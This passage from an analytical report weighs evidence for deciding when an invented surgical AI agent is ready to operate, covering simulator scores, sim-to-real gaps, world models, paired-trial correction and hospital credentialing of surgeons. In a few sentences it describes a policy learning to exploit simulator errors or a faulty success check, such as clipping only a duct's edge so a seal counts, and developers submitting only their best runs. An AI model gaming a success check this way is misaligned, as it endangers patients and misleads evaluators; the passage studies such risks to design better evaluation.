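Ratings of a single video can be biased because the surgeon often chooses which one to send. *Surgeon Skill and Perioperative Outcomes in Robot-Assisted Partial Nephrectomy*, a study of robotic kidney surgery, acknowledges that voluntary submission could have skewed the scores upwards. Developers who pick an agent's best recordings would introduce the same bias. The study's reviewers also had no details of the patient or the tumour, so they couldn't judge whether the surgeon had made the right decisions.

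Software could replace some of the raters. In *Fundamental kinematic indicators predict surgical expertise and clinical outcomes in robot-assisted surgery*, Ueki, Hara and colleagues (2026) recorded instrument movements during 98 robotic prostate removals by 16 surgeons. A program that used 25 measures of movement distinguished operations performed by certified instructors from the rest, with an AUROC of 89%. This fell to 57%, close to chance, for surgeons who were not in its training data, because the program had partly learned to recognise individual surgeons. Simpler models with only three measures did much better, at 79% and 84%.

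The link between surgeons' movements and patient outcomes was less clear. The instructors took an average of 46 minutes to join the bladder to the urethra, compared with 68 for the other surgeons, but blood loss was not significantly different. Four of the instructors' 68 patients had a leak, as did one of the other 30, and five leaks are too few to compare the groups' leak rates. If an evaluator used such a program to score a robot's policy, the policy would also differ from the operators the program was developed on, probably much more than a surgeon from another hospital would.

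A few studies have compared simulator scores with patient outcomes. Among the 26 experts in Chu and colleagues' study, those with ideal virtual reality scores for needle angle and smooth needle driving had patients who were more likely to regain bladder control within three months. In the earlier meta-analysis of 33 studies, the pooled correlation between simulation scores and patient outcomes was 0.24, about half the correlation with performance. This estimate was based on only five studies, and its interval ran from −0.02 to 0.47.

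A figure that low is about what one would expect. If a simulator score predicts patient outcomes only through technique, its correlation with outcomes equals its correlation with technique multiplied by technique's correlation with outcomes. Technique explains 25% of the variation in complications, which corresponds to a correlation of 0.5, and 0.67 × 0.5 is about 0.34. Each extra intermediate step weakens the prediction, even when every individual correlation is fairly strong.

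Trials of simulator training show a similar decline. Only four of the 19 trials that Meling and Meling reviewed measured patient outcomes, and only one of those found a benefit. In that trial, by Zendejas and colleagues, residents practised keyhole hernia repair on a box trainer until they could finish a task in under two minutes twice in a row. Their patients had fewer complications and overnight stays than those of residents who hadn't practised, but similar rates of groin pain and returning hernias at three months.

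Broader reviews are more favourable. *Technology-enhanced simulation for health professions education* compares simulation training with no training across many kinds of medical work. On average, training improved how well people carried out a procedure in tests by 1.09 standard deviations, their behaviour with patients by 0.81 and patient outcomes by 0.50. In *Competency-based simulation training for procedural skills*, Vermylen, Cohen and Cook (2025) found that courses requiring trainees to reach a set standard improved skill much more than other simulation courses did, but improved practice and patient outcomes only slightly more. Simulator training therefore probably helps some patients, but an evaluator can't assume that a large improvement in the simulator means an equally large one on the ward.

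### What a pass is worth for a surgeon, and for an agent

A good simulator score is decent evidence that a surgeon can use the controls and make the basic movements. If the test closely resembled the operation and blinded experts scored it, the score is also useful evidence of how well the surgeon will operate compared with others at a similar stage. That is a good reason to let the surgeon move on to harder practice. Rahimi and colleagues recommend this kind of progression, from the simulator to physical models, then to animal tissue, and only then to a patient with an experienced surgeon watching.

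The developers of the invented gallbladder agent can't use the human correlation of 0.67 to predict its performance in the operating room, because that correlation describes people. If the agent scored higher than 99% of surgical trainees on a standard simulator, the formula would give it less than a 2% chance of being below average in the operating room. The arithmetic would be right, but the result would depend on the assumption that the correlation also holds for the agent.

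Simulator tests, like other surgical exams, are designed on the assumption that human trainees already know certain things, such as how real tissue stretches and tears. According to Rahimi and colleagues, simulators mostly can't test this knowledge, because current technology does not reproduce realistic forces between instruments and tissue, and scores are based on time, motion and errors in the exercise. An AI policy can therefore get the same score as a trainee without that knowledge.

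The invented agent's practice is also very different from that of the gynaecologists in Culligan and colleagues' study, who had operated for years before spending about 20 hours on a simulator. The agent's 40,000 simulator runs may be its only surgical experience, and it may have been trained specifically to raise its simulator score.

The correlation wouldn't be much use for comparing agents with each other either. Developers will usually submit only versions that do very well in simulation, so the scores may all fall between, say, 97% and 99%. If their spread were a tenth of that in the original group, even a correlation of 0.67 would fall to 0.09, and choosing the version with the highest score would be little better than choosing at random.

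The 40,000 runs also can't produce a new correlation of this kind. In the human studies, each surgeon is one data point, with a simulator score and an operating score. A single fixed agent is only one data point however many runs it completes, and it has no operating score until it has worked on real tissue. The evaluator needs to compare the same policy's performance in simulation and on a real robot, which engineers can measure directly.

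## How well simulation predicts what a robot will do

A policy can do almost as well on a real robot as in a simulator, or far worse. *SimRetract* (2026) describes a robot that takes over a retractor (an instrument that holds tissue aside) from a surgeon's hand. The robot, trained only in simulation, grasped the retractor in 94% of simulated attempts and 90% of 50 real ones. *Clinician-AI Collaboration in Endovascular Neurointerventions* (2026) reports that a policy for steering instruments through blood vessels for treatment in the brain succeeded in 81% of simulated runs but only 23% of runs in a physical model.

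*The Reality Gap in Robotics* (Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues, 2025) calls this difference between success rates in simulation and on a real robot the performance gap. It distinguishes this from the reality gap, which is the difference between the simulated and real environments. A robust policy can tolerate some simulator errors and still work on a real robot. But an evaluator can't tell from the simulated score alone whether the performance gap is 4 points or 58.

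### Why a policy fails on the real robot

Contact is hard to simulate. When a gripper closes on real tissue, the tissue deforms, sticks and slips, and friction changes with speed. To save computing time, simulators usually approximate this with single points of contact, simple friction rules or springs. A policy that learned to grip using these approximations may drop real tissue or squeeze it too hard.

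Soft tissue adds to the problem because it changes shape whenever the robot touches it. *Contact-Stable Deformable Tissue Simulation Using Implicit Integration and Live-Pose Grasp Constraints* (2026) describes how engineers turned a recording of a surgical field into simulated organs for testing keyhole surgery policies. Making the organs graspable took more work than reconstructing them, because the calculations became unstable and a simple grasping method dragged the instrument away from its entry port. The model's resolution also changed how stiffly the tissue bent, so a simulated liver can be too firm because of the resolution chosen.

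Simulated camera images often lack the lens flare, colour errors and motion distortion of real ones, so a policy's dependence on what it sees may become obvious only on the real robot. The *SimRetract* system used a mask that picked out the instrument in the camera image. Without the mask, its grasp rate fell from 94% to 88% in simulation, but from 90% to 22% on the real robot. Across eight versions of the system, grasp rates ranged from 80% to 96% in simulation and from 22% to 90% on the real robot.

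Real robots also respond more slowly than most simulated ones. According to Aljalbout and colleagues, most simulators treat a motor as if it produced the requested force almost instantly, but real gears, electronics and communication links add delays. During such a delay, a patient's breathing may move the tissue that a gripper is closing on.

Training can make these errors more harmful, because the policy may learn to exploit them. It can also exploit a faulty definition of success. *Physical AI* (2026) gives the example of a simulator that counts a part as inserted once it reaches the right depth, even if it would not stay in place. If a simulated clip counts as sealed whenever its jaws close around any part of a duct, a policy could learn to catch only the edge and leave a patient with a leaking duct.

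Small errors can also add up over a long task. The blood-vessel policy was still fast in the runs it completed, but the researchers suggest that it failed in others because small control and tracking errors accumulated. In a task with 20 independent steps, lowering the success rate per step from 99% to 93% cuts the share of completed runs from 82% to 23%.

### Ranking policies and predicting a success rate

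Most studies of robot simulators check whether simulation ranks policies correctly. Developers need this ranking to choose the best of several versions of a policy. Researchers run each version in simulation and on the robot, then calculate the correlation between the two sets of success rates, as others have done with surgeons' scores.

An evaluator judging readiness needs the success rate of one particular policy. As with surgeons, a correlation between simulated and real performance can't provide that rate, because a simulator can rank every policy correctly and still overestimate how often each one succeeds.

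Zbinden, Nelson and colleagues (2025), in *Cosmos-Surg-dVRK*, found such an overestimate in surgical tasks. Their simulator is a world model, a program that learns from recordings to predict what the camera will show after each robot movement. They took three policies at two stages of training and tested them on four tasks, including picking up a needle and tying a knot. Each version made ten attempts per task on a real da Vinci research robot, and the world model simulated the tasks from the same opening images. When people judged the simulated videos, the simulated success rates had a correlation of 0.72 with the real ones but were 14 percentage points too high on average.

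The overestimate grew to 32.5 points when the researchers left failed attempts out of the world model's training data. But the ranking of the policies hardly got worse, with ranking error rising from 0.13 to 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1. A developer who checked only the ranking could have missed an error of more than 30 points in the success rate.

### Simulations rebuilt from the real scene

Copying a robot's actual workspace into the simulator can reduce the reality gap. In *Real-to-Sim Robot Policy Evaluation with Gaussian Splatting Simulation of Soft-Body Interactions*, Zhang, Sha and colleagues (2025) scanned a robot's table and objects with a phone. They turned the scans into a simulated scene using Gaussian splatting, which represents a scene as a cloud of soft coloured blobs that a computer can draw realistically from any angle. They modelled each object as a network of springs, and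 adjusted the springs until the model moved like the object in videos of a person handling it. They also matched the simulation's colours to those of the robot's cameras.

The researchers tested four types of policy at various stages of training. The robot had to pack a plush sloth into a small box, thread a rope through a clip, or push a T-shaped block to a target. The correlation between simulated and real success rates was 0.94 for the sloth, 0.90 for the rope and 0.92 for the block. In IsaacLab, a widely used general simulator, it was only 0.24 for the rope and 0.65 for the block, and they could not simulate the sloth stably enough to test it.

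Both the appearance and the physics contributed to these results. Without the colour correction, the correlation for the block fell from 0.92 to 0.53. When the researchers gave all the springs in the toy the same stiffness, the correlation for the toy fell from 0.94 to 0.69.

This is good evidence that a simulator can rank policies on soft objects. It is weaker evidence that the simulator can predict their success rates, because some simulated rates differed from the real ones even when the simulation showed the right trend during training. Zhang and colleagues attribute this partly to remaining errors in the simulation and partly to the small number of trials, 16 to 27 per version. A policy that succeeds 80% of the time could easily score 70% or 90% in 20 trials.

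A living abdomen would be harder to rebuild in simulation this way than a plush toy, because a surgical robot cuts tissue, which may bleed. The evaluator also can't film someone handling a patient's gallbladder before the operation.

### World models

World models avoid some of this work because they learn how tissue behaves from recordings. But their accuracy can vary widely between tasks. In *NVIDIA Cosmos-H-Dreams*, Gamazo Tejero, Zbinden and colleagues (2026) tested a faster surgical world model that responds to a person or policy in real time. Across the same four needle and knot tasks, success rates in the model had a correlation of 0.70 with the real ones. The correlation was 0.77 for pushing the needle through the practice pad and 0.67 for picking it up, but −0.39 for passing it between grippers and −0.24 for tying a knot.

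Each of these figures comes from only six versions of the policies, so the negative ones could be due to chance. But they provide no evidence that the simulator can rank policies on those two tasks. The researchers link the poor results to scenes with thin, overlapping objects. The model sometimes generated a made-up shape for the thread where it crossed itself, and the model might make similar errors with a clip around a narrow duct.

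The faster model also underestimated real success by 12 points on average, whereas the earlier one overestimated it. An evaluator therefore can't correct every world model's estimates by subtracting the same amount.

The test closest to the invented gallbladder claim used the Johns Hopkins policy without its wrist cameras. The policy tried nine times to place a clip or cut the cystic duct on pig tissue. The real robot succeeded seven times, and the simulated robot in Zbinden and colleagues' study succeeded eight times. This is encouraging, but a simulator that overestimated success by 15 percentage points could easily have given the same result.

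Newer world models are better at ranking policies on everyday tasks. *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.98 across six general-purpose policies, with 90 sessions for each. *ProWorld* (2026) reports 0.95 across 12 combinations of policy and task, though its world model still overestimates weak policies. According to the paper's fitted line, a policy that succeeds 20% of the time in reality would score about 27% in simulation, or about 34% if the training data included no failed attempts.

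*DreamTrue* (2026) found that other world models often showed failed grasps as successes. Its training method cut the average error in predicted success rates from 12.9 percentage points to 7.1, measured against a conventional simulator rather than a real robot. An error of 7 points may be acceptable for choosing between two versions of a policy, but it is far too large for checking a claim about 1% of operations.

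Realistic video doesn't guarantee an accurate test either. In *GigaWorld-1*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked people to grade long simulated runs assembled from 324,000 short segments, then compared the grades with automatic measures of video quality. Several measures agreed well with the grades, but some that reward a stable picture gave higher scores to the worse simulators. A world model can score well on those measures by ignoring the robot's actions and producing a still image. They also found that small errors grew as the models built on their own earlier images, and that some models lost track of objects within 40 seconds, much less time than it takes to clip and cut two tubes.

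*WorldFailBench* (2026) tested six world models on sweeping up trash and collecting clothes, and found that which one was most accurate depended on the task and on what the researchers measured. An evaluator therefore has to measure a simulator's error on the task the agent claims it is ready for, even if the simulator has a good record on another task.

### Correcting the simulator with paired trials

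*Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (Badithela, Snyder and colleagues, 2025) introduces SureSim, a method that uses paired trials, in which the evaluator runs the same starting situation once in simulation and once on the real robot.

The evaluator begins by drawing a large number of situations at random from those the claim covers, and randomly selects some of them for paired trials. The simulator runs all of them, while the robot attempts only the selected ones. In the pairs, the average difference between the real and simulated results is an estimate of the simulator's error. Adding it to the success rate in the other simulations gives the corrected estimate:

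corrected rate = simulated rate + average of (real result − simulated result) in the pairs

Suppose a clipping policy succeeds in 90% of 700 simulations. The evaluator also tests it in 60 other situations, once in simulation and once on a real robot with pig tissue on a bench. The policy succeeds 45 times on the robot and 53 times in simulation. In 8 situations it succeeds only in simulation, and it never succeeds only on the robot. The average difference is (45 − 53) / 60, or −13.3 percentage points, so the corrected estimate of its real success rate is 90% − 13.3 points, or about 77%.

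The margin of error depends on how much the results vary. The variance is 0.116 for the differences in the pairs and 0.09 for the 700 simulations, which gives an approximate 95% margin of:

1.96 × √(0.116 / 60 + 0.09 / 700) ≈ 0.09

The corrected estimate is therefore 77%, plus or minus 9 points. The 60 real trials alone would give 75%, plus or minus 11 points. The margin is wider because the real results have a larger variance, 0.1875. Reaching a 9-point margin without the simulator would take about 91 real trials.

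These margins are approximate because they assume that errors in the averages follow a bell curve. SureSim's intervals are valid without that assumption and for any number of trials, so they would usually be wider at the same confidence level. The published intervals have 90% confidence and use partial scores, such as half a point for grasping an object without delivering it.

### When the correction helps

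The correction narrows the margin only if the robot and the simulator tend to succeed and fail in the same situations. The table compares the example with another in which the totals are the same but the individual results hardly match.

| | Results mostly match | Results hardly match |
|---|---|---|
| Both succeed | 45 | 40 |
| Only the simulator succeeds | 8 | 13 |
| Only the robot succeeds | 0 | 5 |
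| Both fail | 7 | 2 |
| Correlation between real and simulated results | 0.63 | 0.03 |
| Estimate from real trials alone | 75% ± 11 points | 75% ± 11 points |
| Corrected estimate | 77% ± 9 points | 77% ± 14 points |

In the second example, using the simulator makes the estimate less precise. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026), a survey, says that combining simulated and real results helps only when the differences within pairs have a smaller variance than the real results. The evaluator cannot check this if developers report only the totals, 45 and 53.

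SureSim's tests on a real robot arm produced both kinds of result. In the first test, a policy that had learned to put a tomato on a plate had to do the same with other objects, mostly toy kitchen items. The test used 60 pairs of real and simulated scores, one pair for each object, and up to 700 further simulations. The robot tried each object from five positions. The correlation between real and simulated scores was about 0.7, and the method needed over 25% fewer real trials than testing on the robot alone would have for the same precision.

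A more general policy for putting objects into a box had a moderate correlation of 0.59. With 60 pairs and about 2,100 further simulations, the method needed over 20% fewer real trials. Nearly all of the benefit came from the first 500 simulations. After that, the main uncertainty was about the size of the simulator's error, and only more pairs could reduce that uncertainty. In the clipping example, raising the number of simulations from 700 to 40,000 would narrow the margin only from 8.9 points to 8.6.

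When the researchers tested the same policy from only the three easier starting positions, the correlation fell to −0.05 and the simulations saved nothing. The robot's average score was 98%, so it rarely failed, and the simulator didn't predict the few failures. This is a bad sign for readiness decisions, because a robot ready for surgery should also succeed nearly every time.

If an evaluator calculates the interval both with and without the simulator and reports the narrower one, that interval is more likely to miss the true rate than its stated confidence implies. Badithela and colleagues offer a version that safely combines the two intervals by calculating each at a higher confidence level. Adding trials until an ordinary interval looks good enough is also misleading. In *Sim-to-Real Betting on the E-Process*, Chen and Weng (2026) propose a way to combine simulated and real results that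 remains valid when the evaluator checks after every trial.

Researchers can also combine paired trials with better simulators. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) applies the same type of correction to scenes rebuilt with Gaussian splatting. If a rebuilt scene predicts individual results more accurately, the differences within pairs vary less and each real trial gives more information.

### Limits of the correction

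The corrected estimate applies only to the conditions the evaluator sampled. If the 700 simulations include inflamed gallbladders but the 60 pairs don't, the correction doesn't measure how wrong the simulator is on inflamed tissue. SureSim's own tests had a similar mismatch, because the extra simulated objects came from an online library, not from the collection the robot had handled. In the moderate case, the policy's average simulated score was 82% on the paired objects but 77% on the extra ones, so the extra objects may have been harder.

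The real trials in the clipping example used pig tissue on a bench, so the 77% is a forecast for more pig tissue on the same bench. The pairs can't reveal errors caused by a living patient's breathing, bleeding or different anatomy. Pairing is also harder with tissue than with toys because the robot can cut a duct in the same place only once, whereas it can pick up the same toy tomato repeatedly. The evaluator therefore has to record each specimen accurately before the robot touches it.

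The policy and the simulator also have to stay fixed. Removing the mask from *SimRetract* increased the gap between simulated and real grasp rates from 4 points to 66, so a correction from the original version would have been useless for the new one. If developers adjust the simulator to match the paired results, the evaluator needs new pairs to check whether the simulator has improved.

Rare serious errors may never appear in the paired trials. If a robot makes a serious error in 1% of operations, there is a 55% chance that 60 paired trials will contain none. For example, the robot might occasionally tear a real liver, while the simulated liver can't tear. If no tear happens in the 60 real trials, the simulated rate, the average difference and the corrected estimate are all zero, and so is the margin of error from the approximate formula. SureSim's own intervals would not have zero width,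 but they would be too wide to confirm the 1% limit in the invented claim.

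## How hospitals decide that a surgeon may operate

Hospitals can't measure a surgeon's rate of serious errors in advance either. A surgeon who wants to start using a robot has often never used one on a patient, and even a very good simulator score leaves plenty of doubt. Hospitals therefore split the decision into steps that give the surgeon increasing freedom, and somebody else checks the surgeon's work before each new step.

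### Credentialing and privileging

People often confuse credentialing, which is a check of a clinician's background, with privileging, which is a hospital's permission for that clinician to perform named procedures there. A heart surgeon with flawless credentials still has no permission to remove a gallbladder. In *Special Session Focuses on Credentialing and Privileging in Robotic Surgery*, Fox (2025) reports that the surgeon Alisa Coker compared credentialing to getting into a garage and privileging to getting the keys to particular cars.

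The Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals, sets standards for both. Under the version in force since January 2026, a hospital has to collect recommendations from people in the applicant's field who know the applicant's work personally. These cover judgement, communication and professionalism as well as technical skill. The hospital also searches a national database of malpractice payments and disciplinary actions. Its medical staff then make a recommendation to the governing body, which makes the appointment. The hospital can't grant privileges on the basis of a specialty certificate alone.

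Hospitals rely only a little on the applicant's own word. Applicants declare that they have no health problem that could affect their ability to do the procedures, but the hospital gets evidence of their skill from colleagues and records.

### One surgeon's route to the robot

Suppose a surgeon has removed gallbladders by keyhole surgery for ten years and now wants to do it with a robot at Stony Brook University Hospital in New York. Stony Brook Medicine's *Criteria for Privileges in Robotic Surgery* sets out how the surgeon can get permission.

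For every procedure on the application, the surgeon must already have privileges to do the same operation conventionally. The hospital therefore has grounds to believe that the surgeon can recognise a cystic duct, choose suitable patients and deal with complications. Conventional skill also provides a fallback during robotic surgery. *What credentials are required for robotic‐assisted surgery in reconstructive and functional urology?* (Harley, Fong and colleagues, 2023) says that robotic surgeons should be able to switch to open surgery if the robot fails or the patient bleeds dangerously, or have an open surgeon on standby.

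Next, the surgeon watches three robotic operations and takes a training course that the hospital's director of robotic surgery accepts. The surgeon has to take the course shortly before their first robotic cases, so that the skills are still fresh.

Stony Brook sets no minimum simulator score. The Royal College of Surgeons of England's guidance *Robotic-assisted surgery* (December 2025) recommends at least 30 hours of simulator or laboratory practice, with scores above 90% on every measure. Harley and colleagues prefer scores above 80% on three tests in a row and consider hours less relevant. Their view is reasonable because a trainee can spend 30 hours practising badly, although a score threshold like the Royal College's should catch some of that.

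The surgeon then operates on patients while a proctor, an experienced robotic surgeon, observes and judges the work. Stony Brook requires at least five proctored cases. The proctor fills in a rating form, and the surgeon must score 3 or more in every category rated.

A minimum in every category is much stricter than a minimum average. A surgeon with a 5 in five categories and a 2 for tissue handling would average 4.5 but fail. However, the rule covers only the categories in which the proctor evaluates the surgeon. If nothing goes wrong in five operations, the proctor may not see how the surgeon handles problems.

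If the scores are good enough, the proctor recommends the surgeon to the director, who makes a recommendation to the department. The department's credentials committee and chief of service decide, along with the division chief if there is one. If they approve, the surgeon can operate without a proctor, but another doctor reviews at least the first five of those cases, and the director can order more proctoring at any time.

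Surgeons who recently did at least 30 robotic cases in training need only three proctored cases, and those who did enough robotic surgery in the past year need none. Both groups still have their first five independent cases reviewed.

Other bodies arrange the steps differently. In its *Robotic Surgery (Urologic) Standard Operating Procedure (SOP)* (2009), since revised, the American Urological Association suggested that hospitals might give new robotic surgeons provisional privileges and decide for themselves how many cases to require before lifting the restrictions. It also said that proctors should stay in the operating room for the whole operation, that their responsibility if something goes wrong should be clear beforehand, and that the patient should consent to their presence and role.

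The table compares the three sets of rules for an established surgeon who is new to robots.

| Step | Stony Brook Medicine | American Urological Association | Royal College of Surgeons of England |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulator or laboratory practice | An approved course, with no set score | Practice on models or simulators, with no set hours | At least 30 hours, with scores above 90% |
| Operations observed | 3 | Enough to learn how robotic and open surgery differ | At least 2 |
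| Proctored cases | At least 5 | No set number: the proctor confirms competence in writing | At least 10, or 5 after a robotic fellowship |
| Proctor's experience | Robotic privileges at the hospital, or approval as an outside proctor | At least 50 robotic cases, 20 of them similar to the one proctored | For outside proctors, more than 100 cases on the same type of robot and five years as a consultant |
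| After sign-off | Review of at least the first 5 independent cases | Review of early results by unbiased colleagues | Regular audit, with a committee's approval to go beyond the first 20 cases |

### Review after permission

The five reviewed cases at Stony Brook are an example of focused professional practice evaluation, a period of close review that accredited US hospitals must carry out for every new privilege. According to the Joint Commission's *Focused Professional Practice Evaluation (FPPE)*, it applies to clinicians without a documented record of performing the procedure competently at that hospital. Surgeons go through it again when they change hospitals or add a procedure, regardless of their board certification, experience or reputation.

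The hospital has to decide in advance what the reviewers will look for, how they will set the length of the review, and when it needs an outside reviewer. The reviewers can watch operations, read patient records, talk to nurses and assistants, and count infections or other complications. Records from elsewhere can supplement evidence from the clinician's work at that hospital but can't replace it.

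The focused review starts on the day the hospital grants the privilege, even a temporary one. It therefore checks a surgeon who already has permission to operate and is treating ordinary patients. Any test that has to protect those patients must come earlier.

Ongoing professional practice evaluation then continues for as long as the clinician has privileges. The Joint Commission's *Ongoing Professional Practice Evaluation (OPPE)* requires hospitals to review each clinician's data at least every 12 months and use it to continue, limit or revoke privileges. Anyone reviewing data on how well a clinician performed a procedure should have essentially equal qualifications. Bad results can send a clinician back to focused review. The hospital has to define the triggers for this, and a single incident can be enough. Privileges also expire after three years at most, so renewing them requires a new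 decision.

The Joint Commission kept these requirements in 2026 when it cut the total number of hospital requirements from 1,551 to 774 (Vargas, *Joint Commission Update 2026*, 2026). It renumbered the standards for focused and ongoing evaluation, but its *Accreditation 360* (2025) describes the expectations for credentialing and privileging as unchanged.

Hospitals don't always do what the standards require. Vargas reports that in 2025, inspectors found failures to meet the medical staff standards in 973 of 2,076 hospital surveys. Three of the top four problems concerned ongoing evaluation. Some hospitals had no data when they renewed a clinician's privileges. Others collected the same figures for everyone, such as how promptly doctors completed their records, which is a poor measure of how well an anaesthetist gives an anaesthetic. Some relied on a department chief's opinion. Inspectors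 also found clinicians doing procedures they had no privileges for.

These figures cover every kind of clinician, so they don't show how well hospitals monitor robotic surgeons. But they are a reason not to judge a system by its written rules. An evaluator who plans to watch an agent closely after release needs to check that someone collects the data and that the data relate to the task.

### Rules that differ from hospital to hospital

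The Joint Commission requires a process but lets each hospital set the numbers. A 2021 review of robotic surgery policies at 42 US hospitals found that they required an average of 3.24 proctored cases before a surgeon could operate unsupervised. The range was 1 to 10.

Most of the policies (81%) had rules for how surgeons keep their robotic surgery privileges. Those that set a minimum number of cases required about seven a year on average, with a range of 1 to 15. Only 26% limited the time between cases. The reviewers rarely found descriptions of objective performance tests or monitoring of patients' outcomes, and concluded that the policies were probably inadequate to ensure that surgeons were proficient.

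The review is a few years old and covers 42 hospitals, a small share of those in the US. Still, it would be hard to explain differences this large by the hospitals' patients or surgeons. If good evidence showed how many proctored cases a surgeon needs, some of these hospitals would be ignoring it.

Burke, Devine and colleagues (2025), in *Robotic surgery governance structures*, searched for independent guidelines on how hospitals should run robotic surgery programmes, excluding those from robot makers and any on orthopaedic surgery. They found only three, all from British bodies or a society covering Britain and Ireland. The guidelines disagree on the number of proctored cases, with one recommending at least ten and another advising against any set minimum or maximum.

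The numbers can also change quickly. The Royal College's 2023 guidance, one of the three that Burke and colleagues reviewed, asked for at least nine hours of simulator training. Two years later, the figure for simulator and laboratory practice was 30 hours. The Royal College explains that it bases its numbers on expert opinion and broad trends in the evidence. It describes long-term evidence as sparse and asks readers to treat the numbers as indicative.

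### Why case counts are weak evidence

Three smooth operations show little about the risk of rare injuries, and a surgeon may still be a beginner after them. Harley and colleagues cite a study of two surgeons who had each done 300 keyhole operations for vaginal prolapse before they switched to a robot. The study found a learning curve of 78 cases, based on bladder and bowel injuries. At Stony Brook, routine case-by-case review could end after ten cases.

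The number of cases a surgeon needs also depends on their training, which a fixed count doesn't reflect. Harley and colleagues report that in robotic pancreas surgery, surgeons who learned from the pioneers were about 250 minutes faster than the pioneers had been, starting with their first case. They began at a level that had taken the pioneers more than 90 cases to reach.

Counting a surgeon's past operations works particularly badly when the operations are rare and varied. In reconstructive urology, for example, a surgeon may never do enough of any one procedure to reach a required minimum. A hospital could count different procedures together, but ten different operations provide less evidence of skill at any one of them than ten of that kind.

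Even two cases of the same operation may not be comparable, because the proctor may have done part of the work. Harji, Mohan and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling robotic surgery*, questioned ten experienced proctors in bowel surgery in the UK and Ireland. Three only gave advice, five gave advice but took the controls when problems arose, and two operated jointly with the surgeon to demonstrate technique. A log that records only "five proctored cases" does not show these differences. For an agent, the log would have to record every takeover and what the agent was about to do when it happened.

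At the meeting that Fox describes, Thomas Varghese, a chest surgeon at the University of Utah, said that surgeons who do more than three proctored cases are much more likely to have "sustained success", and that those who do more than 20 cases in the first 90 days are more likely to keep up with the new technology. These findings are useful to a hospital that has bought an expensive robot and wants surgeons to use it. They don't show that patients are safer after the fourth case, and they may only reflect that keen, capable surgeons do more cases.

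### The people who sign

If counts are weak evidence, a lot depends on the proctor's judgement, and proctors have doubts about it. Proctors in Harji and colleagues' study described having to sign off surgeons after one to five cases. One found this hard because "I have only seen a few cases" and they were all different procedures. The proctors also had no standard framework for judging competence and did not need a teaching qualification.

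The robots' makers choose and pay these proctors. Most of the proctors valued their relationship with the company, but some described pressure to use extra instruments to promote them. They had no say in which surgeons the hospital and the company picked for training, and sometimes thought the choice was wrong. To say so, a proctor has to disappoint both the surgeon and the company that pays the fee. Burke and colleagues see the same conflict of interest and suggest using proctors from the surgeon's own department as more become available.

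The Royal College also prefers proctors from within the hospital. But when a hospital has to bring one in, its guidance requires someone on the robot company's approved list. The equivalent for an AI agent would be an examiner whom the developer selects and pays.

Proctors may not have the power to protect the patient. The Royal College considers it essential that the proctor can take control at any point during a surgeon's early cases. But according to its guidance, proctors visiting the UK from Europe or the US can give advice but can't legally take over part of the operation. The American Urological Association recommends obtaining consent, yet none of the ten proctors in Harji and colleagues' study had a consent discussion with patients that focused on the proctor's role. The proctors were also unsure who would be legally responsible if something went wrong.

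### What experts want instead

*Expert Consensus Recommendations for Robotic Surgery Credentialing* (2022) offers the most detailed alternative. Its researchers invited 28 US robotic surgery experts to a conference, drew up 91 possible criteria and asked the experts to vote on them in three rounds. At least 80% of the experts agreed on 76 of the criteria. The experts wanted hospitals to grant privileges based on video of the surgeon operating and clearly defined, objective benchmarks, and then to keep monitoring results. The conferences behind this work included people from hospitals, surgical societies, government and industry, according to ISE's *Robotic Surgery*.

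Assessing surgeons by video would be better than counting their cases. A video shows what the surgeon did, and reviewers can watch it without knowing whose work it is. Video ratings have also predicted complications in at least one operation, gastric bypass, whereas there is little evidence for requiring any particular number of proctored cases. But the vote on the 76 criteria shows only that experts agree on them. Nobody has yet shown that surgeons who meet the criteria injure fewer patients.

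Tou and colleagues are more cautious in their European guideline on bowel surgery, recommending only that hospitals "could" consider credentialing and rating the evidence as very low quality. They found no data linking credentialing to how well surgeons perform or how patients fare, and they call for research to validate the criteria in the American consensus. They also couldn't make a recommendation on whether supervised training should depend on demonstrated competence, because the studies they found didn't measure its effect on operating or on patients.

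The Royal College's guidance falls between the two. It keeps minimum case numbers but warns that volume alone can't establish competence. It calls for video where possible and for a committee at each hospital to approve surgeons and track their results. It also says that competence may be specific to one type of robot, so a surgeon who changes machines may need more training and more proctored cases.

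The guidance now generally puts less weight on how many operations a surgeon has done and more on how well they did them. This is also the right approach for judging an agent, since an agent can make a large number of attempts overnight.

### The case for the system

It would be unfair to judge a hospital by its number of proctored cases alone. Our gallbladder surgeon has already shown, over ten years of keyhole surgery, that they can remove a gallbladder. The five operations under a proctor only have to show that the surgeon can do it with new tools. One of the proctors in Harji and colleagues' study described this as "teaching the platform not the operation". The 78-case learning curve suggests that learning the new tools can still be difficult.

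Several weak checks can also combine into a strong one. Suppose a course, a proctor and a focused review would each miss 30% of the surgeons who aren't ready. If their mistakes are independent, only 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3, or about 3%, of unready surgeons get past all three. But if the course tests nothing and the reviewer trusts the proctor's letter, the figure rises to 30%. Stony Brook's committees probably add less protection than the same number of independent committees would, because they all hear from the same proctor. The later review of independent cases adds more, because another doctor looks at different operations.

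The system also leaves the decision to hospital staff, who know their own surgeons, patients and equipment, and who see the complications. Coker argues that surgeons should lead on these policies, because otherwise people with no clinical expertise will write them. Burke and colleagues propose that the anaesthetist and the senior theatre nurse sign off each proctored case along with the proctor and the surgeon, which would make it harder for one person to approve a colleague without proper scrutiny.

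Local control can also leave a hospital without a policy. Coker drafted a robotic credentialing policy at Johns Hopkins, but the hospital's leaders rejected it because they wanted to avoid bureaucracy and leave the matter to departments. Surgeons kept using the robots. A few years later, after lawyers for injured patients had started asking about surgeons' robotic training and privileges, the hospital's malpractice insurer announced that it would not cover robotic cases without a policy. Johns Hopkins then adopted one.

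This story is partly encouraging, because an insurer with money at stake forced a leading hospital to act. Liability gives a hospital a reason to have rules, but it doesn't determine what the rules should be. By Coker's account, the insurer asked for "a robotic credentialing policy of any type", so a bad policy might have satisfied it.

The lack of evidence that credentialing works doesn't show that it fails, because its effect is hard to test. The obvious experiment would let half of a group of surgeons operate without any checks, and few patients would agree to be treated by that half. Researchers could compare hospitals that require one proctored case with those that require ten, but the hospitals would differ in other ways too. For now, an evaluator can borrow the system's structure with some confidence, but not its specific numbers, such as how many proctored cases to require.

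### What carries over to an agent

Granting permission for named procedures suits AI agents well. An agent permitted only to clip a cystic duct should not remove an appendix, just as a surgeon with that single privilege should not. The permission should also name the machine, as the Royal College's rule on types of robot suggests.

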